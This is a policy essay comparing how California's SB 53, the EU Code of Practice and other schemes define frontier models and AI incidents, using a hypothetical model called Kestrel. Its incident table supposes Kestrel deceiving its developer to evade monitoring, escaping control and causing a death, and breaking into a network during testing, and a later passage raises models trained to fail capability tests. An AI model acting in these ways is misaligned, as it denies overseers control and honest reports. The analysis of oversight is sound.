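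Small changes can also add up. The EU's chapter reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If Kestrel gains one point on a benchmark with each update, it gains ten points over ten updates, though each gain looks minor. The chapter requires a reference model to have gone through a full risk assessment or to predate the chapter, but doesn't clearly stop developers from switching to a newer reference model with each release. Testers would notice the total gain if they always compared Kestrel with the same early version.

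Retesting everything isn't realistic either. If the company updates Kestrel every two weeks, testers who need 20 business days will finish two versions behind. The chapter allows lighter tests at set points, such as a certain date or a change in tools, with fuller assessments if the lighter tests show a problem. A developer must normally also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

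### What counts as an incident?

Once people are using Kestrel, governments also learn about it from incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The EU uses the term "serious incident", and its Code of Practice sets the reporting deadline by the type of harm.

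| What happens | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies Kestrel's weights, but nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
| Kestrel breaks into a company's network during a test and does minor damage | Probably no report | Probably within 5 days |
| An attack using Kestrel seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | Probably no report | Within 2 days |
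| Kestrel gets out of its developer's control and causes one death | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Within 10 days |
| Kestrel deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk but causes no harm | Within 15 days | Probably a near miss, with no separate report |
| Conversations with Kestrel seriously damage one user's mental health | No report | Within 15 days |

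If each of these happened once in a year, the EU would receive five reports and California two, and only the death would be reported to both. The European rules are stricter in most rows, but only California's clearly require a report of harmless deception, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Several entries are marked "probably" because the texts are ambiguous. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" must itself reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the European Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. Amendments to SB 53 help explain the gap around theft. They narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

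From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying details. Any difference between its total and a European one will mostly reflect different definitions of an incident. The choices California makes now could also spread. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that early decisions, including how to sort incoming information about incidents, will shape the state's oversight for years, and notes that California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

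Governments could agree on the facts to record before agreeing on which incidents are serious. The European Commission already has a form for general-purpose models, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code requires the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved, among other details. California requires much less, mainly a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. If both used the longer list, each could apply its own threshold to the same record. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, a different category, similarly aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

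Near misses would be the most useful addition, since deaths caused by frontier models should be rare and lessons from them come too late for the victims. The EU's chapter defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers must consider near misses when they review their risk assessments, but they don't have to report each one separately.

Even identical definitions wouldn't guarantee that institutes see each other's reports. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, state agencies, the governor and the legislature, but it doesn't list foreign institutes.

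### Four ways to agree

The most ambitious plan is a single definition of "frontier model", possibly the capability-based one that the Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to write in consultation with companies. If Congress adopted it, California's reviewers would have to align their definition with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A similar move in Europe has some support. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested exploring thresholds based partly on capabilities.

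The plan would work well for Kestrel, but the United States would then have two federal capability definitions, CAISI's and the NSA's, unless Congress replaced one. Europe would also have little reason to let an American agency decide which companies have duties under European law.

A translation table would require less change than a shared vocabulary, because legislators could leave their laws as they are. It would list the national categories and show what follows from each. For example, any model above California's compute threshold is also above the EU's, but not the other way round. A tester could use the table to see which duties Kestrel has. The entry for "covered frontier model" would be nearly empty because its test is classified, and somebody would have to update the table whenever a law changed.

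SB 53 already puts a version of this idea into law. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking California's law. Only federal rules qualify, so reporting an incident to the EU wouldn't meet California's requirement.

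The institutes could also avoid definitions by keeping a joint list of named models to test. Wren, the small model that hacks well but falls below both compute thresholds, could be listed as soon as somebody noticed its hacking ability. If the institutes updated the list every three months and new models appeared at a steady rate, a model would wait about six weeks on average to be added, so many would already be in public use by then. The list would also have to name versions, and companies might object to foreign officials knowing about their unreleased models.

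The remaining option is to agree only on how to report a test. Evaluators would give the model version, the access they had, the kind of evaluation, the number of attempts, the score and its uncertainty, and the date, even for a model that no law covers. This option is closest to the Network's existing guidance, and it would probably be the easiest to adopt because it wouldn't change any company's legal duties. But a regulator couldn't use a report format to decide whom to regulate, and the format would be little use to outsiders if governments kept the reports secret.

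An institute could combine these options, using the list to choose Kestrel, the common format to report its score and the table to find out which legal duties follow.

### What Common Criteria got right and wrong

Governments have tried something similar for ordinary IT products. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of things like firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates. About thirty countries now take part, though some only accept certificates and don't issue them.

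Under the scheme, the company first names the "target of evaluation", the specific version and configuration of the product that the certificate will cover. It then writes a "security target" that lists the threats, the assumptions about where people will use the product, and the protections it is supposed to have. A licensed laboratory checks the product against these claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. For common types of product, a "protection profile" sets shared requirements, so that buyers can compare two firewalls tested in different countries.

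Kestrel's target of evaluation might be the 3 May version, with its filters on and its browser disabled. The security claim might be that an outsider with an ordinary account, $10,000 and two weeks has at most a 5% chance of getting a working attack on a specified kind of server. A French tester and a Canadian tester could check that claim without agreeing on what "secure" means in general. The shared profile would have to specify how to estimate that probability, and estimating it for a language model is much harder than checking that a firewall blocks a forbidden connection.

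Common Criteria also rates how thoroughly evaluators checked a product, from level 1 to level 7, which buyers can easily mistake for a rating of how secure the product is. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, against a profile that assumed well-managed and non-hostile users. Those assumptions were a poor fit for computers on the open internet, and Microsoft kept having to patch serious flaws. The certificate accurately described what the evaluators had checked, but a buyer who read only the level could easily have expected too much.

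Careful evaluation can miss flaws too. In 2017, researchers found that widely used Infineon security chips, including certified ones, generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 national identity cards that used the chips.

Evaluations often take many months, and by the end the company may be selling a patched version that the certificate doesn't cover. The scheme lets a company extend a certificate to a product with minor changes after analysing their impact, but major changes need another evaluation. AI testers would need the same distinction, but it is harder to apply to models because a little fine-tuning can remove refusals across many subjects.

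The countries also came to trust each other's certificates less than they had hoped. They originally recognised certificates up to level 4, but since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product follows a jointly developed profile. Agreement on general terms was enough for countries to recognise each other's basic checks, but recognition of deeper ones came to depend on detailed requirements for each type of product.

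Another weakness is that companies choose and pay the laboratories, which gives a laboratory a reason not to be the strictest in the market. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would avoid this for the American cyber test by having the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

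Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on the functions an organisation performs. A hospital network or an electricity company could then see why it did or didn't qualify for early access to Kestrel. The extra assessment would take time and money, though the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts. The assessment would make the classified verdict more trustworthy inside the United States. The assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the American government, so an allied institute might still want to run its own tests.

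### What harmonising could cost

A shared threshold is harder to revise than a national one. Suppose ten governments must all approve a revision, and each has a 90% chance of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten approve it that year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real governments influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but one reluctant member could leave every country with an outdated threshold. Letting a technical body update the threshold would help, if governments were willing to give up that much control.

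Agreement can also form around weak requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus in American state bills that developers should publish safety frameworks, but a company can publish a weak one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress adopted the same rules and stopped states from going further, the rules would be much harder to strengthen later.

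Developers would also have more reason to stay just below a shared line. A company that trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations today avoids California's rules but not Europe's. If Europe raised its threshold to 10²⁶ to match California's, the same company could avoid both. A shared capability test could have a similar effect, because companies might train a model to refuse or fail the tested tasks while leaving related abilities intact. Changing the tasks regularly and keeping some secret would make this harder, as would giving regulators a power like the Commission's to designate a model that falls below the line.

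### January's standards and the Manchester Compact

One of two near-term chances to settle some of these terms is the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

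The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company could apparently write its own standards rather than meet an industry-wide minimum, and nothing published requires the six sets to match. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so the auditors will need to decide what counts as unexpected. If they used the same definition and reported breaches in the same form, they could produce comparable evidence about containment even without an agreed meaning of "secure". The companies are hiring the auditors themselves, so the problem with Common Criteria laboratories could recur.

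Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree Britain's proposed Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

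Quick incident reporting is probably the best place to start on definitions, because governments could adopt a common record and keep their own legal thresholds. Independent checking would be harder, because the Compact would have to specify who counts as independent and what access they get, and American officials have recently wanted to control that access. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

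The G20's membership also differs from the Network's. It includes China, but not Singapore or Kenya in their own right. A G20 agreement could reach developers that the Network can't, but Singapore, which ran most of the later joint language and fraud tests, would have no automatic seat.
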